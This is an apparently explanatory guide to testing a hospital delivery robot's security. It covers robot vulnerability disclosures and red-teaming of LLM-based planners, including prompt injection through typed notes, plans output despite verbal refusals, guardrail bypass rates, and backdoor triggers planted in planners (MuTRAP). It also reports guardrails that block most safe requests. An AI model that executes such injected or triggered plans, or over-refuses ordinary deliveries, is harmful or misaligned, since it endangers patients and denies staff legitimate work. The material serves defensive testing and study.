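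| What the intruder changes | What the tester checks | Barrier that should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Can a device without a staff login send a request, alter one on its way, or repeat an old one? | Plan checker, for closed zones and for planned waits of more than 60 seconds at a fire door |
| Map | Can anyone but authorised staff change closures or loading points, and does the system log who did it? | Plan checker, if it has its own list of closures |
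| Settings | Who can raise the speed limit, and does the main computer accept an absurd value? | Safety controller, because its settings are fixed |
| Sensor messages | Can a second sender publish lidar data on the robot's network? | Safety controller, if it reads the lidar over its own cable |
| Software update | Does the robot install an unsigned or altered update, or an old version with known flaws? | Signature check, then the safety controller, if the same update cannot replace its program |

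Testers have to verify each condition marked "if" in the last column on the real machine. The hospital robot's plan checker fails its condition because it shares the task planner's world model, which is why it missed the deleted closure. The hospital could fix this by sending signed closures to the plan checker through a separate channel.

A loading point moved beside a fire door would get past both barriers for the same reasons as the bogus pick-up. A simple timer that moves the robot away from a fire door after 50 seconds would help more than another check of the plan.

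These attacks on the map have a precedent. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) reports that anyone on the network of a MiR robot could use publicly known default credentials to read its stored data, including indoor maps. According to a related record on releasealert.dev, an intruder with default credentials could also insert or delete data. In the hospital, even an intruder who could only read the map would learn where the fire doors are.

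### What testers have found in real robots

Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a colleague spent seven days examining the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Unauthenticated messages on the robot's DDS layer gave them full control of its computer. They also got into a later software version by tampering with ready-made action programs stored in the robot's phone app. Testers of the hospital robot should therefore treat any stored or reusable plan, like the map and settings, as something an intruder might change.

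In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that controls locomotion in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that one requires the attacker to be at a neighbouring position on the network and the other requires them to be within Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth attack also relied on a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function.

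Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but he tried this on only two robots in one room. The cloud mistake is probably the more useful warning for a hospital with a fleet, because a test that covered only the robot and not its maker's servers would have missed a necessary part of the attack.

The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, which armed forces use, had problems closer to the hospital's SR3. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) lists three high-severity flaws in the robot's control app and reports no fix. Missing authentication let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it, manage its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. Poor session control let a second user take part in a live session unnoticed. Messages were not protected in transit, so an attacker could disconnect the operator and keep them from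 regaining control.

On the hospital robot, strict authentication would make a forged stop command harder to send, but it may also delay or reject a genuine one when a certificate has expired. After any security change, testers should therefore check that the handset still stops the robot within 1 second.

### Why disclosed flaws are not a random sample

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group has links to the hacker conference DEF CON, and VicOne, which sells security for robots and vehicles, helped build the database. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the first results. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 records about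 robots themselves, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that this figure is its own assessment and not a count of proven attacks.

These figures cover only the flaws that researchers have found and published. Suppose that robots contained 100 flaws exploitable over a network and 100 that required touching the hardware. If researchers found and published 40 of the network flaws and 10 of the hardware flaws, network flaws would make up 80% of the published flaws but only half of all flaws. The 79% in the database could therefore partly reflect where researchers looked.

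Cost and convenience affect which robots researchers test. Laflamme and his colleague paid for their Go2 themselves, which few people could do with a hospital robot. Earlier findings also attract more research on the same maker. Other researchers had disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models in September 2025, as reported in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) states that all of Unitree's models use firmware from one codebase, so a single record can cover a whole range of products. A robot with no entries in the database may be secure, or nobody may have bought one and tested it.

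Some flaws found in testing never receive a CVE number, the standard identifier for disclosed flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues found 38 flaws in three consumer robots and decided not to request CVE numbers for them. One of the makers had told them that it did not accept reports from outside researchers.

Counts of published flaws are also a poor guide to attacks. TechRadar reports that in the water industry, the manufacturer Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, but none of them appeared in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, but attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers through default or missing passwords. A hospital shouldn't choose a robot by counting its published flaws, and testers shouldn't assume that their own robot has the same mix of weaknesses as the database. The bogus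 pick-up beside a fire door wouldn't appear in such a database, because it can work without any software flaw.

### Tests run by AI

The 38 flaws came from a test of CAI, an AI agent for security testing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave it the product names of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. CAI looked for the robots' network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. People supervised and guided the assessment, and intervened when tests reached the makers' cloud servers.

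The agent found 9 flaws in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. Shared credentials in the lawnmower made it possible to send commands to 267 connected machines. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication. The researchers confirmed 16 commands on the window cleaner, including motor control.

The work took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers acknowledge that these times are approximate and not controlled measurements. In their abstract, they also claim that finding the flaws would once have required months of specialised research, which seems inconsistent with the 33-hour estimate. A separate team that tested the exoskeleton without the agent needed about 5 hours and got similar results. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, so an independent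 comparison would be very useful.

Some of the 38 findings are less solid than others. Two of the exoskeleton findings came from reading decompiled code, with no working attack, and one of the window cleaner findings appeared only once. So a hospital that buys an AI-driven test still has to pay somebody to check the output.

A case from outside the study also suggests that hacking robots now requires less expertise. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer using AI, wanted to steer a DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller and found that he could control about 6,700 of them. The access checks on DJI's servers were at fault, so the case may be stronger evidence of poor server security than of AI reducing the expertise required.

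Faster testing changes the hospital's attack tree from the previous section. That tree estimated 30 hours to get into the map server. If AI shortened that work by the ratio in the study, it would take about 6.4 hours, and moving the loading point would take 7.4 hours in total instead of 31. With badge readers on the tablets, the bogus request takes 21 hours, so the map becomes the easier target. The ratio is too rough to rely on the exact number, but estimates of attackers' effort go out of date quickly, and the hospital should redo them when the tools improve.

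Defenders benefit too, because AI makes it practical to repeat a broad search after every software update. Coverage grows mainly in the parts of a robot that resemble other connected devices. The study describes flaws in logins, stored passwords, radio links, updates and cloud accounts, but it doesn't examine whether an intruder could make a planner choose a dangerous route. People who know the robot and the building still need to test that, and the hours AI saves on the search are best spent on this work.

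### Confirming a weakness without causing an accident

Testers need to confirm a suspected weakness, since a scanner may misread a program's version or miss a protection elsewhere. They use the smallest action that proves the weakness exists. To show that they can edit the hospital's map, they add a closure in an empty storeroom and leave the real closures alone. In the window-cleaner test, the researchers likewise sent the robot harmless test content to show that it accepted unsigned firmware data.

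Open Robotics' *REP 2006*, the policy for reporting flaws in ROS 2, prohibits tests on operating robots without the consent of their owner or operator, because people could get hurt. The hospital's consent doesn't by itself make a test safe, so the testers work first on a copy of the software, then on the robot with its wheels off the floor, and finally in a closed hall with a dummy in place of a patient. The test plan sets the detailed rules.

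### From control of a computer to an injury

Reports of robot security flaws often move quickly from saying that an attacker can fully control a computer to saying that people are in danger. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) gives an example from LeRobot, a popular open-source framework for robot learning, in which a flaw could let an attacker on the network run any program on the server that computes the robot's actions. The article reports the Cloud Security Alliance's concern that this server is in the hardware's direct control path, so whoever controls it also controls the commands to the robot's joints.

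An intruder who can send a harmful command is dangerous on a robot with nothing between the server and the joints. If a working, independent safety controller stands between them, the command may not cause a harmful movement. Testers must therefore trace the effect step by step, recording whether the false data reached the world model, whether the task planner changed its plan, whether the plan checker accepted the new plan, whether the wheels moved, whether the safety controller intervened, and which requirement the robot broke, if any.

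Testers can do much of this in simulation. VicOne (2026) offers a free extension for NVIDIA's robot simulator that shows whether an attack makes a robot leave its task or its operating boundaries. A simulation that leaves out the safety controller, or models it as perfect, cannot show whether the real one would withstand the attack, so the last steps need the physical robot.

Suppose the testers take over the hospital robot's main computer and order it to drive at 1 m/s towards a dummy. The robot brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop, and its safety controller adds a margin of 10 cm. Ignoring reaction time, it starts braking 0.6 m from the dummy and stops 10 cm short. Nobody would be hit, but the robot breaks SR2 for 1.1 seconds, because it travels the first 0.4 m of the 1 m zone at full speed and then takes another 0.7 seconds to slow to 0.3 m/s.

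An intruder in the same position could also send the robot into a closed ward or park it at a fire door, and the safety controller would not prevent either. So although an intruder could not use this robot to injure someone by ramming them, they could still use it to spread an infection or block an escape route.

The first of those conclusions depends on the safety controller being independent of the main computer. To check this, the testers publish false lidar messages that show an empty corridor while the dummy stands in the way. If the robot still stops, the safety controller doesn't rely on those messages. The testers also try to change the controller's program and settings from the main computer, to restart the controller while the robot is moving, and to send the wheels commands that bypass it.

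The stop handset gives an intruder another way to reach the safety controller, since someone on the hospital's wireless network might attack the receiver without going through the main computer. The testers block the handset's signal and check whether the robot stops. If it keeps driving, staff can still press the button on the cabinet, but only if they can reach it in time. A robot that stops whenever it loses the signal would satisfy SR3, but an intruder could easily make it violate SR4 by blocking the signal.

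Published tests can leave much of this work undone, as the consumer-robot study shows. The exoskeleton's motor commands could be reached over Bluetooth without a login, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call a potential risk to the wearer's physical safety. They also found a possible code error that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm it with a working attack. To show that an attacker could injure the wearer, a tester would have to send the dangerous command with the device on a test stand and measure whether its two separate motor controllers carried it out, limited it or rejected it.

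## Red-teaming planners built on language models

An attacker can pursue three of the 12 attack goals for the hospital robot without breaking in. Anyone who finds an unlocked ward tablet can type that a closed ward has reopened, ask for a pick-up beside a fire door, or send a new request before staff have released a stop. The task planner has to read typed requests to do its job, so the hospital cannot block this route as it would close an open network port. The testers have to find out how often these requests end in a breach, and which part of the robot stops the others.

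### What changes when the planner reads language

Unlike conventional software, which keeps commands and data separate, a language model receives both as one stretch of text. Nothing in that format forces the model to treat one sentence as an order and the next as information. Suppose the tablets let staff attach a note to a loading point. If somebody writes in a note that ward 2 is open again, the planner may send the robot through ward 2, even though the nurse who made the request never mentioned it. Testers should therefore list every piece of text that reaches the model, including any writing that a camera picks up, and treat each one as a possible route for an attack.

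Harmless rewording can also change the plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "pick up" a red ball from a table than when told to "grab" it off the table. Language models handle such changes well when they only produce text, so the weakness seems to arise when text is translated into action.

BadRobot, a set of attacks covered in the survey, showed that a model can refuse a harmful request in words and still output the plan for it. Someone used to testing chatbots would record a successful defence, but the robot would execute the plan. Conversely, many attacks borrowed from chatbots fail on robots because the model agrees to the request but writes a plan that contains logical errors or calls functions the robot doesn't have.

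### Varying ordinary instructions

Testers need to know how the robot handles harmless requests before they try hostile ones. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automated this check. The researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and the short name of a task, such as "open drawer", and had it write instructions that described the task correctly but might be hard to follow. GPT-4o wrote five sets, and the software kept the most varied one. The robot then tried each instruction in simulation, and the instructions it failed to carry out became examples for GPT-4o in the next round.

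A robot-control model called 3D-Diffuser succeeded on 90% of the standard instructions in one benchmark, CALVIN, but on only 53% of the new ones. In another, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. The researchers suspect that the model learned very little about how people talk from RLBench's standard instructions because they follow templates. OpenVLA, a model about 35 times as large, fell from 76% to 31% at picking up a drinks can. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but not "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can." The researchers found no clear pattern in OpenVLA's failures, so listing phrases to avoid in a manual would not help.

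Some of the failures were unsafe. In one run, 3D-Diffuser received an instruction to rotate a block in place, and objects fell off the table. The paper gives only a few such examples and no rate, so it shows that harmless requests can cause damage but not how often they do.

These models date from 2024 and turn instructions directly into movements, without a separate task planner, so the percentages don't apply to the hospital robot. The CALVIN result may also overstate the problem for ordinary users, because the later rounds deliberately built on earlier failures. For RLBench and OpenVLA, one round was enough. The method is still well suited to the hospital, where testers can collect real requests from the wards, have a language model reword them, and ask a nurse to strike out any that nobody would say. If one in 20 of the remaining requests sends the robot to the wrong ward, the testers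 have found a problem that can occur without an attacker.

Instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail also lowered the success rate of a different model, GR-1. Testers can therefore search for difficult wordings on a simulated copy of the planner and try the ones that cause the most failures on the real robot. This greatly reduces how much the real robot has to drive.

### Five stages from request to breach

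A harmful request has to get through several stages before anybody is in danger. Testers should record for every attempt which of these events occurred:

- Request accepted: the model agrees in words to do what the attacker wants.
- Plan produced: the model outputs actions that would breach the requirement if the robot carried them out, whatever the model wrote alongside them.
- Plan executable: this robot has every action and place in the plan, and each action's preconditions hold.
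- Plan passed: the plan checker lets the plan through.
- Requirement breached: the robot does in the building what the requirement forbids.

Suppose the testers try 200 times to reach the attack goal for SR1. Ward 2 is closed, and in each request they claim in some way that it has reopened.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Request accepted | 120 | 60% |
| Plan produced | 126 | 63% |
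| Plan executable | 90 | 45% |
| Plan passed | 18 | 9% |
| Requirement breached | 12 | 6% |

The model agreed to 120 attempts and refused 80. It wrote a harmful plan in 110 of the attempts it agreed to and 16 of those it refused, so harmful plans (126) outnumbered agreements. The robot couldn't execute 36 of these plans because they named places or actions it doesn't have. The plan checker rejected 72 of the other 90. It passed the remaining 18 because the map wrongly records the ward's linen room as part of the corridor outside, so the checker found no closed zone on the route. In six of those 18 runs, a nurse pressed the stop button before the robot reached the door.

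A report could accurately put any of the five percentages in its headline, but only the 6% is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attack goal. The denominator also matters. The company that sells the plan checker could truthfully advertise that the checker stopped 80% of executable harmful plans, and a critic could reply that two thirds of the plans it passed ended in a breach.

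Counting the earlier stages is still useful because it shows where to repair the robot. Here, correcting one map entry would have stopped all 12 breaches, while retraining the model to refuse more often might have stopped none. The counts also show how much the robot's safety depends on a single barrier. If a software update disabled the checker, up to 90 of the 200 attempts could end in a breach instead of 12.

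A high acceptance rate for the bogus pick-up beside a fire door is not a fault, because a delivery robot should accept delivery requests and can't tell that this one is harmful. For this attack goal, the testers can spend little time on the first stages and concentrate on how long the robot stands at the door.

### What guardrails stop and what they cost

A robot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also have to measure how many safe requests the robot refuses and how many ordinary tasks it fails.

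*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested guardrails on both unsafe and safe instructions. A guardrail is software that inspects requests, plans or actions and blocks those it classes as harmful, so the hospital robot's plan checker is one kind. The researchers attached six guardrails, in 12 configurations, to the same simulated household robot, which had 17 skills and worked in more than 80 simulated floor plans. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which they disguised with five published types of attack.

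The paper's bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervened, which is close to "plan passed". Its hazard success rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the harm happened in the simulator. The table gives results for the configurations whose drawbacks the paper reports most fully, with GPT-4o as the planner and unsafe results averaged over the five attacks.

| Guardrail | Bypassed | Harm occurred | Safe requests blocked | Safe tasks completed |
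|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.7% | n/a | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for each action) | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision on plans, text only | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision on plans, text and image | 66.1% | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard on plans, text only | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| EMBGuard on plans, text and image | 66.2% | 31.2% | 19.4% | 50.5% |
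| RoboSafe (a language model checks each action) | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe was the best defense, but it left the robot nearly useless because it also blocked most safe requests. If the hospital robot received 200 safe requests a day and each defense had the same error rate as in the tests, RoboSafe would block 182 of them, text-only EMBGuard 62 and AgentSpec about 7. Blocked deliveries are also a safety problem, because samples spoil and nurses who stop trusting the robot look for ways around its protections.

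Even without a guardrail, the robot completed only 65% of its safe tasks. Some of the attacks that caused no harm probably failed for the same reason, which is that the planner could not carry out long tasks of any kind. A more capable planner might therefore do more harm under the same attack, and GPT-4o was already an old model by October 2026. The researchers repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and got the same ranking of guardrails, which supports the ranking but not the absolute rates.

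Adding camera images made both trained classifiers, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, easier to bypass. The researchers suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen dilutes the warning signs in the text. But the classifiers also blocked fewer safe requests when given images, so they may have become less likely to block any request. Separating the two explanations would require adjusting the versions with and without images until they blocked the same share of safe requests, then comparing their bypass rates.

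The harm rates are not always consistent with the bypass rates. Attacks bypassed RoboGuard, the temporal-logic checker, in 82.1% of runs but caused harm in only 23.9%. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to have a rejected plan rewritten, but that is hard to reconcile with their definition of a bypass. If RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of runs, the harm rate should have fallen from 48% to about 30%, not 24%, even if all of those runs would otherwise have ended in harm. Either a rewritten plan doesn't count as an intervention, or results vary considerably between runs. Under one of the attacks, RoboSafe's harm rate (4.35%) was slightly above its bypass rate (4.01%), presumably because a guardrail that checks each action can intervene after harm has occurred.

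Guardrails also take time. RoboGuard needed 7.6 seconds of its own processing per safe task and RoboSafe needed 22.8, while the trained classifiers needed less than one second. Few people would mind an 8-second wait before a delivery starts, but if the robot has to replan while it stands at a fire door, the same wait uses an eighth of the minute that SR4 allows.

The paper ranks the guardrails by the average of five scores. This puts a text-only version of Llama Guard first, even though 20% of attacks on it ended in harm. A hospital would do better to set the highest harm rate it can accept, rule out any guardrail that exceeds it, and then compare the costs of the rest.

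### Checking plans with temporal logic

RoboGuard's language model writes its formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic so that a statement can cover a whole sequence of states. G*p* means that *p* holds in every state from now on, and F*p* means that *p* holds now or in some later state. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then". SR1, which forbids the robot to enter a zone marked closed, becomes, for every zone *z*:

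G(closed(*z*) → ¬in(*z*))

If ward 2 is closed, a plan that leads from ward 4 through the corridor and ward 2 to the laboratory fails the check, because closed(ward 2) and in(ward 2) are both true in the third state, which makes the statement in brackets false. If somebody has deleted the record of the closure, closed(ward 2) is false in every state and the same plan passes, although the formula is still a correct version of SR1.

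The states must also cover the whole route. RoboGuard's formulas refer to actions such as "go to this region", so a rule that only forbids going to ward 2 would not catch a trip to the laboratory that passes through ward 2. SR4 needs a logic extended with time limits, because G and F describe order but not duration. SR2 depends on speed and distance at each moment, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that linear temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on the robot's dynamics.

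RoboGuard joins the formulas for all its rules with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each action in the plan. If it ends in a state marked as safe, the plan goes ahead. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, each in ten wordings and three kinds of surroundings, for a total of 210 runs per attack. Two of the behaviours, entering a keep-out zone and blocking an emergency exit, closely resemble breaches of SR1 and SR4. The attack success rate rose from 2.3% to 5.2% when the attacking software had access to the world model and the formulas and could adjust to them.

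The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the failures came from the formulas, which a language model writes. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing them, attack success rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong formula. A request combined a harmless errand with leaving an oven on and its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), where "!" means "not", which forbids the robot from ever turning the oven off. The automaton then passed the dangerous plan. In the paper's experiments, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of an error of this sort. Testers can catch many such errors with little effort by giving the checker two known plans for each rule, one that it must reject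 and one that it must pass.

RoboGuard's measured performance varies widely between studies. Taheri and colleagues found an attack success rate of 5.7% on its original set of harmful behaviours, close to the original result, while Wang and colleagues found harm in 24% of runs in simulated homes. The difference in hazards probably explains part of the gap. RoboGuard's original rules covered privacy, physical harm to people and hazardous areas, whereas the household tasks included fires, electric shocks and poisoning. A hospital that adopts the software therefore has to repeat the test with its own rules and map rather than rely on a published success rate.

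Taheri and colleagues propose RuleGraph, a planner also from October 2026. Its rules are plain sentences rather than temporal logic, and a language model judges whether a plan obeys them. RuleGraph splits a request into parts, discards the harmful ones and sets a goal from the rest. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, corrects that plan until it obeys the rule, and merges the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies all the rules.

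No attack succeeded on 70 purely harmful requests or on 97 longer requests, most of which mixed safe and harmful parts. RuleGraph handled 84% of the longer requests correctly, compared with 16% for RoboGuard and 20% for SafePlan, another checker. Handling a mixed request correctly meant completing every safe part and nothing else. RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a purely safe set.

The researchers wrote the 97 requests themselves to expose this weakness in existing checkers, so the large gap partly reflects their choice of requests. They measured harm in the final plan, before a robot acts on it in a building, and zero successes in 97 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. Mixed requests are still worth adding to the hospital's tests. If a nurse asks the robot to deliver samples and then wait at the fire door until she comes, it should deliver the samples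 and refuse to wait there.

### Errors of automatic judges

Testers who make thousands of attempts usually let a language model decide whether each plan or outcome was harmful. For tasks with a stored end state, Wang and colleagues compared objects in the simulator with that state, and they used GPT-4o to judge the rest. Taheri and colleagues had people check every label their model assigned.

Such judges make two kinds of error, measured by precision (the share of flagged plans that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful plans that the judge flags). In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges of household plans. They started from 750 harmless plans and inserted harmful behaviours, sometimes with five or more innocent steps between the harmful ones. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do something else, move the cup to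 the table, and much later serve coffee in it, without any single step looking alarming.

When the judges read the whole plan at once, all six had a precision of at least 90%, but some missed a large share of the harmful plans. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters missed more of them than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model is not necessarily a better judge. PROTEA tries to improve detection by having the judge examine one action at a time, with an updated record of the relevant objects. Each judge assessed each plan only once, so the experiment does not show how often a judge would give different verdicts on the same plan.

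An automatic judge can have high precision and still miss serious breaches. Suppose it reviews the 200 attempts on ward 2 and flags 10, of which 9 are among the 12 real breaches. Its precision is 90%, and people who check only the flagged runs will find one false alarm and conclude that the judge works well. The other three breaches are among the 190 unflagged runs, which nobody checked. If people also check 40 of those at random, they have about an even chance of finding at least one missed breach. For physical runs, where a breach is rare and serious, it is better to check every run or to measure breaches directly with sensors.

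### Triggers hidden in the model

All the attacks described so far reach the planner through what it reads. An attacker can also tamper with the model before the hospital receives it, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in a request.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted such triggers in planners based on seven open language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The same Binghamton University group built PROTEA. When a request contained a trigger, the planners wrote the full harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, their plans were free of the planted behaviour at least 99.4% of the time, and they did about as well as untouched planners on ordinary simulated tasks. The researchers also had a real robot arm carry out one of the plans with a toy knife and a toy hand.

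The work received wide notice after the researchers presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported it in October. The right word works only if the attacker has already supplied the training data used to adapt the model to its task, or controlled the adaptation itself, so the headline overstates who could do this and to which robots. The 97% to 100% figure also refers to plans produced, with no plan checker or safety controller to block them.

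Tests of behaviour can easily miss a trigger because they include only requests that somebody thought of. The hospital's testers could run thousands of realistic deliveries without ever typing the trigger, and every result would look normal. Adding odd words to ordinary requests helps somewhat. In the version with 20 triggers, other words set off the harmful plan by accident in 1.6% of cases. At that rate, a tester who added a random odd word to each of 200 requests would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. But a more precise trigger would be set off by accident less often, and a list of odd words might never include a trigger made from an ordinary phrase.

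The hospital also checks the model's origin by asking who trained the model, who adapted it to deliveries, who supplied the examples, and who could have changed them. A digital signature can show that the model on the robot is the file the supplier released, but not that the supplier's training data was clean, so the testers also inspect the examples for strange words paired with strange plans. The original company discloses nothing about its training data, but if the robot's manufacturer adapted the model with its own examples, the testers can at least examine those. This matters because Al Nahian and colleagues tampered only with a small set of parameters added to the main language model, so a clean record for the main model would not have revealed the tampering.

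Neither approach can prove that a model has no trigger, so the testers should also assume that it has one, bypass the model, and give harmful plans directly to the plan checker. SR1 forbids a route through a closed ward whatever caused the planner to choose it, so a good checker should reject that route every time.

### Testing one cell step by step

The following procedure covers the cell for SR1 and instructions, in which a request claims that a closed ward has reopened. Steps 3 and 4 would produce the 200 attempts in the earlier table.

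1. Fix the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, before the first attempt. Here the robot fails if any part of it crosses the threshold of a ward on the staff's own closure list, as measured by cameras that don't depend on the robot's map. The testers also write down what counts as reaching each earlier stage.
2. Run ordinary requests under the same conditions and record how many the robot refuses or fails. Repeat them whenever the model or a guardrail changes, since a lower attack success rate may only mean that the robot has become less useful.
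3. Vary the wording and the scene. Ten wordings in four scenes make 40 combinations. The scenes differ in where the robot starts, which ward is closed, and whether the way round is longer or blocked.
4. Repeat each combination five times without changing anything, because the model's output can vary. Report the share of attempts that succeeded and also how many combinations succeeded at least once. Twelve breaches spread over 12 combinations point to an unreliable planner, while 12 breaches from three combinations point to something specific that an attacker could use again and again.
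5. Tell the testers at which stage each attempt stopped, and let them adapt to the defence. When Taheri and colleagues gave attacking software this kind of feedback, its success rate against RoboGuard rose from 5.7% to 10%. Keep these results separate from the first 200, because they answer a different question about the attacker.
6. Have two people independently check a random sample of the automatic judgements, including runs that the judge called harmless, and every run in which the robot came near the ward. If they find a missed breach, they review all the runs by hand before anyone calculates a rate.

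## Searching simulation for situations in which the planner fails

Whether the hospital robot breaks a requirement often depends on where people and objects are and when they move. A patient who steps out from behind a linen trolley may have plenty of room, but if the patient steps out half a second later, the robot may hit them. Testers can't write out every case by hand, and they can't put patients in front of a moving robot. A failure search can run thousands of simulated deliveries, using each outcome to choose what to try next.

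The simplest alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws people's movements and sensor errors at random from a model of ordinary conditions. If a breach occurs in one delivery in 100,000, testers will need about 100,000 runs to see it once.

### The most likely path to a failure

A search that can simulate any event, however unlikely, can make almost any machine fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. The paper's method, adaptive stress testing (AST), therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure.

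AST divides a run into *n* short steps. At step *t*, the simulated building is in state *s*ₜ and the search program chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a change in a patient's walking speed or an error in a lidar reading. A probability model *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) describes how likely that disturbance is in that state. The failure set *E* contains every state in which the robot breaks the requirement. The program tries to make

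*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

as large as possible, on the condition that the final state *s*ₙ is in *E*. It learns to do this from a reward:

- log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) for each step before the end
- a constant *R*, which is zero or positive, if the run ends in failure
- −*d* if the run ends without a failure, where the miss distance *d* measures how far the run was from one

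Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. Before any run has failed, the miss distance helps by showing which run came closest to failing.

Suppose the lidar's error in measuring the distance to a patient is normally distributed. An error of *z* standard deviations then has a log-likelihood of −*z*²/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every error. In a run of three steps, the robot breaks SR2 if all three errors are 2 standard deviations, or if one error is 4 and the other two are zero. The first path has a log-likelihood of 3 × (−2²/2) = −6 and the second has −4²/2 = −8. The first path is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so AST would report three moderate errors in a row rather than one large error.

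This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, as Lee and colleagues do. Real lidar errors are often correlated. If a glass door causes the same error of 2 standard deviations in all three readings, the path requires only one unlikely event, and its log-likelihood is roughly −2 instead of −6. Testers who use the wrong probability model will still find failures, but they will rank them in the wrong order of importance.

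The penalty for a harmless run must also be large enough that such runs don't outscore failures. With *R* = 0, the first path scores −6. An uneventful run loses nothing for its disturbances, so if the robot stays 2 m clear of a breach, the run scores −2. The program would therefore learn to produce uneventful runs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by subtracting a large constant from every run that ends without a failure.

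An attacker can create situations that would rarely arise by chance. Three beds may be very unlikely to end up side by side across a corridor, but a visitor could arrange them that way in a few minutes. For the hospital's attack goals, testers can replace the log-likelihood of each disturbance with a penalty for the effort needed to cause it, as estimated in the attack tree, so that the search returns the easiest attack it can find instead of the most likely accident.

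### Tree search and the aircraft study

AST works with any method that learns from rewards. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the existing branches from the starting state, favouring those that have scored well or that the program has rarely tried.
2. Add a new disturbance at some point along the way.
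3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimate for every branch on the path.

In the first step, the program picks the disturbance *x* with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*))

Here *Q* is the estimated reward from that point on, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s*, and *N*(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the program has tried *x* there. Suppose one branch has an estimate of −20 after 90 visits and another has −25 after 10. With *c* = 10 the program returns to the first branch, and with *c* = 20 it tries the second. The search may miss a different kind of failure if *c* is low, and it becomes almost random if *c* is high.

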